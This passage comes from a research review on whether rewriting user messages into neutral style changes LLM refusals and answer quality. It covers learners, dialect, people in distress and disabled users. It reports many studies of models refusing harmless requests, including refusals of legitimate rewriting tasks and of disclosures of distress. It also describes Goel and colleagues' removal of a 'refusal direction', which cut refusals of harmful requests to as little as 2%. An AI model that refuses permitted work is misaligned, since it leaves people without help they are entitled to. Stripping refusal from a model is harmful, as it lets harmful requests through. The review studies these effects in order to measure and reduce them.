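| Verb | 3.5 points | 7.9 points |
| Preposition | 4.1 points | 12.4 points |

Preposition errors probably do the most harm because prepositions show how the parts of a sentence relate to each other. When that information is unclear, the models tend to fall back on what is typical. Marcuzzi and colleagues did not test rewriting, but a rewriter is also a language model and could make the same mistake, replacing an ambiguous sentence with a clear one that contains the stereotype.

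Real learner English also includes unusual word order and awkward phrasing, which these artificial errors do not capture. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) covered more of this range in *Lost in Translation* by having a language model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency, from very poor to excellent. They then had 34 open models answer 5,000 of the resulting prompts, and another model rated the replies from 1 to 5.

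Prompt quality had several dimensions, each with four levels. Moving up one level in a dimension was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in reply quality. Replies from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

Content (how relevant and developed the ideas were) and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation) mattered most. Vocabulary and grammar mattered less. In a smaller comparison of prompts with similar meanings, those with better grammar even got slightly worse replies. A rewriter can fix spelling and punctuation, but it can't develop a user's ideas without inventing some of them.

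*How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) also found that spelling errors hurt performance the most, while phrasing typical of second-language speakers had little effect. The errors mainly made models worse at following instructions and did not reduce the quality of the translations.

These experiments on errors and fluency suggest that learner errors usually lower answer quality a little. None of them measured refusals, so they don't show whether the errors also make a safety check more likely to block a message.

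### What refusals across languages can and cannot show

If a model rarely refuses questions in any language, a few errors in English will probably not make it refuse often. *HealMed* (2026) reports how often models explicitly refused open-ended medical questions in nine languages, including Swahili and Zulu. Out of 3,600 replies per model, GPT-5.4 gave two refusals, o4-mini one and Gemini 3 Flash none. The older GPT-4o gave 16, 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu.

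Besides the refusals, average answer quality across ten mostly open models was 0.94 points lower in Swahili than in English on a five-point scale, and 1.26 points lower in Zulu. GPT-5.4 showed no overall loss in the lower-resource languages.

Refusal rates vary much more between languages on prompts designed to provoke refusals. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, built a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 61% of the English prompts, 16% of the Japanese, 8% of the French and 1% of the Italian. The researchers suggest that models are more cautious in languages where their safety training is weaker, but Llama 2 refused by far the most often in English. They generated the prompts separately for each language, so some of the gap may come from differences between the prompts.

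This pattern is a reason not to treat the medical results as a strict limit. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* found that GPT-5.2 refused harmless prompts in English but none in Swahili, and proposes that the model reacts to particular English wording. Unlike someone writing in Swahili, a learner writing in English still uses that wording.

Harder prompts also leave more room for learner errors to change how often requests are blocked or refused. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that on OR-Bench-Hard, a harder version of OR-Bench, an input classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2%. Nobody appears to have tested whether adding learner errors to such prompts changes these rates.

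### When the task is itself a rewrite

In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to "detoxify" hateful posts while preserving their meaning, a task close to style neutralization. The request is legitimate, but the models refused or added moral commentary in 3 to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the English dataset. A rewriter could likewise refuse to rewrite a message in which a user quotes abuse and asks how to respond.

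Spanish had the highest refusal rates of the five other languages compared, at more than 40% for Gemma 2 9B. Im and colleagues suspect informal register or idioms, but elsewhere they blame swear words. Swearing can't explain most of Gemma's refusals, since only about a quarter of the refused Spanish posts contained any. The register explanation is plausible but untested, and the posts came from different datasets in each language. The posts were also not written by second-language speakers, so the study provides little direct evidence about learners.

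The researchers then translated English posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini detoxify them, and translated the results back. False refusals fell from 11.8% to 1.1%. The researchers think models refuse less in Chinese partly because they fail to recognize harm, so fewer refusals may again mean weaker protection.

### Would a neutral rewrite help?

In placement (b), where the chat model receives only the rewrite, the rewriter must correct more misunderstandings than it creates. The MMLU results give a sense of how accurate it would have to be. Qwen2.5-32B scored 82.8% on clean questions and 80.3% when about 20% of the words contained errors. Suppose a rewriter removes every error but changes the meaning of a share *e* of the questions, and the model gets all of those wrong. Rewriting then helps only if

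82.8% × (1 − *e*) > 80.3%

This means the rewriter may change the meaning of at most about 3% of questions. With errors in 10% of the words, the limit is about 1.4%.

A good correction might help more with a real chat message than with a test question. The researchers kept the answer options free of errors, which could have helped the model work out what a garbled question meant, and a chat message has no such options.

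Rewriting only messages with high perplexity, as Jain and colleagues suggested, would affect learners unevenly. Misspellings raise perplexity, but careful learners may write more predictably than native speakers. Marcuzzi and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which tools for detecting AI-written text wrongly flagged essays by second-language writers, apparently because the essays had low perplexity. A perplexity filter might therefore skip a careful learner's message but rewrite a hurried learner's misspelled one, which is harder to interpret correctly.

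## What is lost when a message written in distress is made neutral?

Dialect or learner English can in principle be translated without changing the user's request. But in a message written in distress, the emotion is often part of what the person is reporting. A rewriter instructed to remove fearful, desperate and sad tones, as Panda and Rai's was, can therefore delete information the reply depends on, even when it follows its instructions exactly.

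Suppose someone writes "i cant keep going like this, is it even worth calling the doctor again". A neutral version is "Should I contact my doctor again?" It keeps the question, and "again" still shows that there was an earlier call, but it drops two clues. "Is it even worth" suggests that the earlier call didn't help, so a good reply might explain how to describe the problem differently or ask for another doctor. "I cant keep going like this" could mean that the symptoms are exhausting, or that the person is thinking about suicide.

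Even experts can't always tell from one message what someone needs. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of indirect expressions of distress, built with ten mental-health experts in Singapore. The experts stressed asking a follow-up question when a single message is unclear and warned against treating refusal or referral as right for everyone. When three peer supporters and three clinicians each labelled the same 30 messages, two people in the same role chose labels that overlapped by only about half on average. Rewriting a message as a neutral question removes a chat model's reason to ask what the person means.

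### How often does rewriting change the apparent risk?

To build their benchmark, Tan and colleagues had language models rewrite posts about distress as chat messages, search queries and answers to an intake form. They told the models to preserve the facts, the emotional direction and the level of risk. Two of the researchers each reviewed 180 rewrites, 90 of which both reviewed. They judged that 10.1% failed to preserve severity, either by playing down a crisis or by turning vague distress into acute risk.

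An automated judge found severity failures less often than the human reviewers did. The researchers compared 22 rewriting setups and excluded any in which the judge found such failures in more than 5% of rewrites. The human reviewers apparently checked rewrites from the three models that passed, and they found at least twice that rate. A designer who relies on a language model to confirm that a rewriter keeps signs of risk could therefore miss many failures.

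A style neutralizer might do worse, because it is instructed to remove emotion rather than preserve it. But turning a forum post into a search query changes the text more than rewording a chat message does, so the 10.1% figure is a reason for concern, but not an estimate for neutralizers.

Coded language adds another risk. The Singapore experts mentioned "sewer slide", which some young people write in place of "suicide". A rewriter that fails to recognize the expression could treat it literally and remove the reference to suicide.

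Models also respond less protectively when risk is only implied. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) compared simulated conversations in which users were explicit about their situation with others in which they were vague. The models' average score for offering safety interventions was 2.89 in the explicit conversations and 1.55 in the vague ones. A rewriter that softens an explicit message could therefore make a model less likely to offer a safety intervention.

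### When emotional wording causes a false refusal

Neutralizing a message can also help people in distress. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) took requests from four safety benchmarks and put a first-person emotional statement before each, leaving the request unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B refused 17.19% of the harmless requests in their plain form and 21.35% with the emotional statement. The researchers also describe soft refusals that offer only reassurance.

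The emotional openings shifted the internal activity of both models tested toward refusal when the request was harmless, but not consistently when it was harmful, so the extra refusals seem to add little protection. A rewriter that removed only the emotional opening should return Llama's refusal rate to 17.19%.

This is the best direct evidence that neutralizing could reduce false refusals for distressed users, but the gain is only about four percentage points, and most of the refusals would remain. Some of the requests also come from sets designed to provoke refusals. As in Panda and Rai's test, the emotion was added artificially. In the message about the doctor, by contrast, the emotion and the question are in the same sentence, and each helps explain the other.

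Miao and colleagues also reduced the problem without changing the user's words. They used activation steering, the general technique Wu and colleagues used for dialect, to reverse the shift that emotion caused in the model's activations. Llama's refusal rate for harmless emotional requests fell to 18.75%, and the model still answered none of the harmful ones.

### Tone and typing errors in medical messages

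Emotional wording can also change the advice a patient gets. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered about 200 patient messages and case summaries in nine ways without changing the clinical facts, then gave the altered texts to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model. "Colorful" versions added words such as "wow" and "really". "Uncertain" versions added hedges such as "maybe" and "kind of", which the researchers associate with health anxiety.

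The table shows how these changes affected how often the models' advice to patients was to manage at home. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, from rerunning the original message.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to "manage at home" | Wrongly changed to "manage at home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
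| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Across all nine changes, the advice shifted about 7 percentage points more often than for unchanged messages, and the share of patients wrongly advised to stay at home rose by about 4 percentage points. Someone who writes expressively about a serious symptom could therefore receive less care than someone who describes it flatly. This is a strong argument for placement (b), in which the chat model receives only the neutral version.

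Some of that benefit doesn't require removing emotion. Writing entirely in lowercase, as the person asking about the doctor does, led to nearly as many wrong "manage at home" recommendations as colorful wording did. A simple rule could correct the capitalization without changing any words.

The models are old. A language model also wrote the colorful and uncertain versions, so real patients' messages may have different effects. A follow-up, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), compared the same kinds of models with 36 medical students. Changes in style affected the models' choices more than the students', which suggests that much of the models' reaction was not sound clinical judgment.

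When the students read an AI-written summary of a simulated consultation instead of the original case description, they recommended fewer tests and referrals, and more care at home. The models' recommendations did not shift in this way. A company whose staff review users' messages for danger should therefore not assume that a fluent rewrite can safely replace the original.

### What a refusal feels like to someone in distress

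For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the users had experienced refusals while seeking support.

One man talking about aging mentioned that a single drink now made him tired. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt it was no longer on his side and began to worry about how the company might use what he had said. Another user described feeling shame. She found soft refusals harder to deal with than open ones, because generic language appeared in a conversation that seemed to be continuing normally. One professional thought a hopeless person would probably take a refusal to mean "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

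Neutral rewriting might not have prevented these refusals. The remark about alcohol was already calm, so the topic probably triggered the reply, and a faithful rewrite would have kept the topic. Users and professionals wanted the chatbot to ask what a person meant before refusing, which is harder if a rewriter has already removed the ambiguity.

These accounts come from a small group, and refusals can also help. One man was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but he later decided that it had been right. On a seven-point scale, users rated the psychological effect of refusal scenarios at 3.64 on average and professionals rated it at 4.07, both close to neutral.

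The wording of a refusal may make it more hurtful. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that most of the 16 models they tested justified refusing harmful requests on ethical grounds, which blames the person asking. Someone who discloses distress and gets the same kind of reply may feel accused of doing something wrong.

### Do models treat a disclosure like a harmful request?

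A disclosure of suicidal thoughts is usually a request for support, not for help with causing harm. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested whether models treat the two requests alike. They gave eight models 3,247 social media posts from three datasets in four conditions: the post alone, with a label describing its suicidal or self-harm content, with a response protocol developed by clinicians, and with both.

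Another language model checked whether each reply engaged with the person. It also checked for 29 faults, such as ignoring what the person had said, stigmatizing them or giving inaccurate information.

When given only the post, Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 20.9 to 28.4% of disclosures, depending on the dataset, compared with 9.5 to 18.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.3 to 7.0% for GPT-4o mini. The other five models nearly always engaged, but engaging did not guarantee a good reply. On posts from a Reddit forum about suicidal thoughts, the share of replies with at least one fault ranged from 17.8 to 63.9% across models. The most common fault was inattention to the disclosure, which a neutral rewrite could only make worse.

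The researchers then looked for the cause of the refusals inside the models:

1. They recorded a model's internal activity on ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out anything about suicide or self-harm. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gave a "refusal direction" d.
2. They measured how strongly each disclosure activated this direction. For a randomly chosen pair of one refused and one answered disclosure, the refused one scored higher 73 to 90% of the time in Phi-4-mini and 88 to 93% in Llama.
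3. They removed the direction from the model's internal state h while it ran. With d̂ as the direction scaled to length 1, the new state is h′ = h − (h · d̂)d̂.

After the last step, Phi-4-mini's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 95% to 12%, and Llama's fell from 87% to 2%. Both models also refused fewer disclosures, while removing a random direction had little effect. The models therefore seem to turn away people in distress partly through the same mechanism that refuses dangerous requests, though this does not prove that they classify a disclosure as a dangerous request.

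However, removing the refusals did not make the replies safer. About half of the Reddit posts selected for the table had originally drawn a refusal, so the starting rates are higher than those above.

| Model and condition | Failed to engage | Named the suicide or self-harm risk | Had at least one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, unchanged | 35.3% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, refusal direction removed | 18.6% | 38.4% | 71.4% |
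| Phi-4-mini, label and clinicians' protocol | 1.7% | 100.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | 34.0% | 73.7% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal direction removed | 0.3% | 52.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, label and clinicians' protocol | 0.5% | 100.0% | 2.8% |

Across the two models and three datasets, suppressing refusal increased the share of faulty replies in five of six comparisons. The clinicians' protocol reduced that share in 22 of 24 comparisons, even without the label. The protocol also did more than suppress refusal. When the researchers restored the refusal-related activity in Phi-4-mini while it was using the protocol, refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies had a fault.

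Goel and colleagues did not test rewriting, but a neutral rewrite could resemble suppression by making the model more willing to answer without making it better at responding to distress. A rewrite could also weaken the protocol, which gives different instructions for crisis, elevated and standard levels of concern. For example, "Should I contact my doctor again?" contains nothing to indicate a level above standard.

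A rewriter could also make the opposite mistake and describe the sender as "a user with suicidal thoughts". This might lead to more faulty replies. In the label condition, adding the label to the full set of Reddit posts cut Llama's refusals from 12.9% to 1.2% but raised its share of faulty replies from 55.5% to 71.8%. For some models, the new faults included suggesting irrelevant support services and escalating needlessly.

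The results depend on an AI judge and on a list of faults that several of the same researchers had developed, although the judge did not know which condition produced each reply. The posts also came from public forums, not private chats.

### What chatbots do when the disclosure reaches them

Current chatbots reliably recognize a clear disclosure. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, each beginning with a statement of suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity. The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply 99.7% of the time, even when the user expressed only a passive wish to be dead. In placement (b), a rewriter that deleted such a statement would remove the cue for this recommendation.

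The scripted user then declined the help. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first "no", while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer chatbot stopped sooner. The Claude models still asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply, even after they stopped recommending help. Gemini was more persistent in recommending help, but after the user changed the subject, it asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies.

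The odds that a chatbot would return to the referral after the change of subject were ten times as high when the user had stated suicidal intent as when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead. A rewrite that makes intent sound milder could therefore affect the rest of the conversation as well as the first reply.

Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help, only 2.0% asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. One of the scripted user refusals did give a reason: "you're the only one I can actually talk to". A rewriter might turn this into "I would prefer to continue this conversation", which removes the sign that the person feels isolated.

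*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental-health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The most common reason for turning to AI, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry someone, and 27.7% had thought their problem was not serious enough for professional help. People who feel this way may already play down their distress, which leaves fewer signs of it for a rewriter to preserve.

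The survey also found that respondents who got more generic or repetitive replies reported worse outcomes, even after the researchers accounted for their level of distress. Neutral rewrites could lead to more such replies because they would make different users' messages more alike. The survey finding is a correlation, however, and relies on people's own reports.

People at higher risk were also less keen on a standard handoff. Respondents ranked six replies to a suicide disclosure, and the researchers scored how much they preferred crisis resources or a human handoff to continued, tailored engagement. The score was +1.30 for people without recent suicidal thoughts and +0.07 for those with two or more markers of risk. Rewriting a message into neutral style removes details needed to tailor the reply.

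### Weighing fewer refusals against missed crises

A rewriter that removes alarming words could spare many people a false refusal but hide a few people's crises. The average refusal rate is a poor guide to whether this is worthwhile, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a system receives 2,000 harmless emotional requests for every 100 messages from people in crisis. If rewriting lowers false refusals by 4.2 points, the most that the results for Llama would allow, it prevents about 83 of them. If it also hides the danger in 10 of the 100 crisis messages, it prevents about eight false refusals for each missed crisis.

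The ratio of 20 to 1 is invented, and both rates are rough. The refusal rate comes from unusually sensitive requests, and the other is loosely based on a 10.1% failure rate that includes exaggerated risk as well as missed risk. But the two errors have unequal consequences. People can see a refusal and rephrase the request, but if their warning sign disappears, they get a normal-looking answer and may not try again.

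Even a low rate of missed crises would affect many people on a large service. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so that is about a million people a week.

### What California's companion chatbot law requires

Removing a warning sign could also create a legal problem in California. Since January 2026, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has required the operator of a companion chatbot to maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers the user to a crisis service "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm".

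The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over time. It exempts bots used only for customer service, some video-game characters and certain voice assistants. Because the definition depends partly on what a system can do, it might also cover a general-purpose chatbot that people use for company.

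The duty to refer depends on what the user expresses, not on the text that reaches the safety check. If a user states suicidal thoughts and the rewriter removes them before the check, the user has still expressed them but gets no referral. An operator could argue that the law requires it to maintain a protocol, not to catch every case. That argument would be weaker if the protocol routinely deleted the words it was supposed to detect.

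The law does not specify whether an indirect message such as "i cant keep going like this" counts as expressing suicidal ideation. A court may have to decide, because a person injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees and a court order.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. An operator that measured only rewritten messages would need evidence that the rewriter preserves signs of suicidal thoughts. A rewriter that erased these signs would lower the number of referrals in the operator's public report, and readers could mistake the drop for fewer users in crisis.

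## What is known about disability-related writing?

A user may mention a disability, as in "I am deaf. Which smoke alarm should I buy?", or the disability may affect how they write. Researchers have tested messages that mention a disability much more than writing affected by one. A faithful rewriter has to keep the word "deaf" but will change unusual spelling or phrasing, so evidence about one kind of text is weak evidence about the other.

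### Text that mentions a disability

Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, used Perspective API to score short, harmless sentences for toxicity, from 0 to 1:

| Group named | "I am..." | "I will fight for..." |
|---|---|---|
| None ("a person", "people") | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Blind people | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Deaf people | 0.44 | 0.42 |
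| People with mental illness | 0.62 | 0.54 |

With a threshold of 0.50, a system would flag only the two sentences about mental illness. The effect was also much smaller in natural text. The researchers replaced "he" or "she" in 1,000 Reddit sentences with a phrase that names a disability. Phrases that American guidelines recommend, such as "a person with depression", raised the score by only 0.007 on average, while discouraged phrases, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057.

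In *Automated Ableism*, Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) found larger effects in two versions of toxic-bert, the classifier that Ghimire tested on AAE. They inserted different terms into the same social media sentences. The two versions gave average toxicity scores of 0.48 and 0.25 with everyday disability terms such as "autistic", "deaf" and "blind", compared with 0.08 and 0.06 with terms for people without disabilities. The everyday terms also included "mentally handicapped", a dated phrase that may have raised their averages.

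Clinical terms such as "hearing loss" and "autism spectrum disorder" scored only 0.10 and 0.07 for toxicity. A rewriter that replaced "autistic" with a clinical term could therefore lower a message's score without changing the facts. But *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that most autistic people prefer to be called autistic. The replacement would matter little in placement (a), where only the safety check receives it, but in placement (b) the chat model might repeat the clinical term to the user.

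Clinical terms do not improve scores with every tool. VADER, which measures how positive or negative a text is, scored them lower than everyday terms (−0.27 versus −0.13). It relies on a list of positive and negative words, so words like "disorder" and "loss" may have lowered the score.

### Do newer systems have the same bias?

The bias varies widely between systems. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation tools in 2024. It measured how well each tool ranked hateful text above harmless text, where 50% is no better than guessing. For text about disability in one partly AI-written dataset, OpenAI's tool scored 93% and Google's 41%. Google's tool also wrongly flagged up to 99% of the harmless text about disabled and Jewish people in that dataset.

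Most of the tools also missed a lot of hate against disabled people. The researchers swapped group names within otherwise identical sentences to find out whether the names themselves caused errors, but they had too few examples about disability to draw a conclusion.

In September 2026, Wang and Song ran a similar test on four language models in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They filled 421 sentence templates with the names of seven groups, including disabled people, and asked the models which sentences were hateful. When only the group name differed, differences in false positives between groups largely disappeared. Some models missed more hate against women or immigrants, but they found no such gap for disabled people.

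This suggests that a capable language model does not have to treat the word "disabled" as a sign of hate. However, only 96 of the templates were harmless, so the test could have missed a small difference. In addition, the models were classifying hate speech rather than screening requests to a chat model.

Real comments about disability are harder to judge than templates. For Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people rated 200 comments on a ten-point scale. The researchers compared these ratings with scores from three toxicity classifiers and four language models of 2024. The averages were:

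| Rater | Toxicity of 175 ableist comments | Ableism of 25 other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifiers | 3.3 to 4.0 | Not rated |
| Gemini | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Claude | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Disabled people | 7.1 | 2.2 |

Some of the largest disagreements were over comments that were polite but patronizing. Disabled people rated the toxicity of "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" at 9.7, while GPT-4 rated it 3.8. Models also erred in the other direction. One comment explained, mostly in capitals, that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated its ableism 1.3, but Claude rated it 6.6 and Llama 6.0.

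Neutralizing tone would probably not fix either error. The patronizing comment is already polite, and a faithful rewrite of the other comment could remove the capitals but would have to keep the slur.

### Does mentioning a disability change the answer?

Even when a chat model answers a disabled user's question, the answer may be worse. *AccessEval* (2025) reports that mentioning a disability led to replies with a more negative tone and more factual errors. The evidence on tone is weak. Depending on the model, 51 to 59% of the questions that mentioned a disability got a lower score on the paper's two measures of tone, but about half would score lower if the mention made no difference and ties were rare. One of the measures, VADER, rates text largely by its individual words, so a reply could score lower because it named the disability.

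*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) asked people to judge how a model's advice changes when the user discloses autism. Some thought the advice treated autistic people as broken. One noticed that the model praised non-autistic users for standing out but urged autistic users to blend in. Others liked the advice for autistic users because it was more specific. A rewriter that dropped the disclosure would remove both the stereotypes and the useful detail.

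### When disability shapes the writing itself

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports the closest test of a classifier on disability-related writing. The researchers ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a 2019 OpenAI tool for detecting AI-written text. The tool flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. After adjustment for length and other features, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the autism forums. When the researchers cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

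The AI-text detector flagged four or five more posts per 1,000 from the autism forums than from the comparison group. Posting in these forums is only a rough guide to who is autistic, and the two groups may also have written about different subjects. AI-text detectors and safety checks are also designed to detect different things. Perplexity, which some defenses use to choose which prompts to rewrite, was nearly the same in both groups, so the study gives no reason to expect that a perplexity filter would single out autistic writers.

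Even if AI detectors rarely mislabel human writing, the risk can affect how people write. In the preface to her dissertation, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025), who is neurodivergent, describes deliberately using simpler language to sound more "human" because a detector might label her writing as AI-generated.

A rewriter could also misread the direct phrasing that many autistic people prefer. *NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I don't like your idea at all", which an autistic person may mean as a neutral opinion but others may hear as harsh criticism. Panda and Rai instructed their rewriter to remove hostile and scolding tones. Suppose a user tells a chat model, "Your plan is wrong. I will not phone them." If the rewriter softens this to "I would prefer not to phone them", the model may keep suggesting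 a call.

No study appears to have directly tested chat models or safety checks on writing by people with dyslexia. The nearest evidence comes from studies of ordinary misspellings. A survey, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), concludes that all the language models tested so far perform worse on misspelled text. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) describes GPT-4 as the most robust model tested, with near-human tolerance for misspellings.

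Tests with random typos may not represent dyslexic writing well. *A Computer-Based Method to Improve the Spelling of Children with Dyslexia* (2015) notes that dyslexic errors differ from regular spelling errors. Some involve a wrong ending, such as "warnment" for "warning". Others can produce a real word, and these are more dangerous because nothing looks misspelled. If someone writes "what dose ibuprofen do to your stomach", a rewriter could produce "What dose of ibuprofen damages the stomach?", which turns a question about side effects into one that seems to be about causing harm. A strong model would probably interpret "dose" as "does", but a small, cheap rewriter might not.

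None of these tests covers people with aphasia, Deaf people whose first language is a sign language, or people who write with communication devices. The research on learner errors is the closest guide for these Deaf writers because English is their second language, but it is a rough one, since signed languages have their own grammar and may lead to different errors. Aphasia makes the meaning harder to recover because the writer may be unable to find the intended word at all.

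### Why short messages make errors more costly

People who use communication devices have good reason to write briefly. Frisch, Wade and colleagues explain in *It's Complicated* (2026) that some users select letters with a switch and may have to press it several times for each letter. Correcting errors can take up much of their time.

A false refusal therefore costs these users far more than it costs others, even if the safety check is equally accurate for everyone. If a system wrongly refuses a share *p* of a user's messages, and the user must then write *n* words again at *r* words a minute, the average time lost per message is

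*p* × *n* / *r*

A false refusal of a 20-word message delays someone who types 40 words a minute by 30 seconds, and a device user who writes 2 words a minute by ten minutes. At a 2% false refusal rate, the average loss per message is about half a second for the first user and 12 seconds for the second. A soft refusal that asks for unnecessary details can cause just as long a delay, and a tired user may give up. A comparison of refusal rates would show no difference between these two users.

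Short messages also force the rewriter to guess more. Suppose a device user writes "pills gone early. more how". The pills may have been lost or stolen. If the rewriter produces "I finished my pills early. How can I get more?", it adds the claim that the user took them all, and a safety check may flag the message for possible misuse. A chat model that received the original could ask "Did you lose them?", which the user could answer in one word.

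Frisch and colleagues expect that AI will increasingly let device users choose whole predicted sentences, and that tired users may accept more of them. A rewriter would then be changing a sentence that may already differ from what the user meant.

### Rewriting that users choose

Some disabled people want software to rephrase what they write. *LaMPost* (2022) presents an AI tool that helps adults with dyslexia write emails. In *TwIPS*, Haroon and Dogar (2024) tested a messaging app with eight autistic people. The app predicts how a recipient might react to a draft and suggests a softer version if the draft seems blunt. Seven participants wanted to keep using all its features. The suggested rewrites got the lowest average rating of the three features, 5.1 out of 7, while explanations of other people's messages got 6.3.

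Ma and colleagues found similar uses in 3,984 social media posts about autism and ChatGPT. One person had ChatGPT turn an angry complaint to a colleague into a calm request that still made clear who had to fix the problem. Avoiding a misunderstanding at work and saving effort are both benefits.

But one user in the same posts came to rely on ChatGPT for every email and called the result "the ultimate masking". Masking means hiding autistic traits to fit in, which can be exhausting. Haroon and colleagues argue more broadly that most communication tools of this kind push autistic people to adapt to other people's norms. This criticism seems to apply to TwIPS, which has the same lead author. Their tool NeuroBridge instead trains non-autistic people to understand direct and literal language.

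### Rewriting that users do not see

The popularity of these tools is not evidence that users would accept style neutralization. TwIPS users see the suggestion, can compare it with their draft and can still send the original, but they could do none of this with a safety rewriter that works unseen.

The purpose is also different, because people use these tools mainly to avoid being misunderstood by other people. Some turn to a chatbot because they don't have to adapt their style for it. One autistic user quoted by Ma and colleagues liked that ChatGPT "won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly". Another had typed "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help" and said the reply helped. A neutral rewrite might be "I am autistic and at a public pool. What should I do?" This is more grammatical, but it leaves out "overwhelmed", the reason for the message.

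The criticism about conformity applies most strongly to placement (b), where the chat model responds only to the neutral version. In placement (a), a hidden rewrite does not pressure anyone to write differently, unless it causes refusals and users learn from them to avoid their usual style.

Disabled people have also said they want control over what AI does to other people's messages. Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Ignorance is not Bliss*, showed 23 disabled social media users several ways to handle ableist comments, including having AI rephrase them. Participants favored content warnings, which let them decide whether to read the original. Many distrusted AI filters and feared the filters would remove harmless posts about disability, such as those with reclaimed words.

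Showing users the rewrite and asking for approval would make neutralization more like the tools people choose to use, but some users would still struggle to catch mistakes. People with dyslexia often do not notice errors as they read, and aphasia can make a rewrite hard to understand. Someone who writes 2 words a minute may accept a wrong version because correcting it would take too long.

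## How could the penalty be measured?

Nobody appears to have sent a chat system the same harmless requests in standard English and a dialect, with and without a rewriter, and counted the refusals. The closest study is *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024), which tested chat models on 1,216 reasoning problems in standard English and in AAE, then repeated the test with an instruction to restate each problem in standard English before answering. Restating generally raised accuracy for both versions, but the models did worse on AAE problems with restating than on standard English problems without it.

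The test problems were unrelated to safety, and each model could still see the original wording after restating it, which placement (b) would prevent. But the same test design would work well for measuring refusals.

### The four cells

The test needs paired prompts: harmless requests that each exist in a standard and a non-standard version with the same meaning. Both versions go through the system with the rewriter off and then with it on, which gives four refusal rates. The penalty is the rise in refusals for the non-standard version minus the rise for the standard version:

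penalty = (dialect with rewriter − dialect without) − (standard with rewriter − standard without)

Here is an invented example:

| Version of the request | Refused without rewriter | Refused with rewriter | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.5 points |
| Dialect | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.0 points |

The penalty is (6.0 − 3.0) − (2.5 − 2.0) = 2.5 percentage points. Subtracting the standard group's rise removes any harm the rewriter does to everyone. This is also how much the gap between the two groups widens, from 1.0 point to 3.5.

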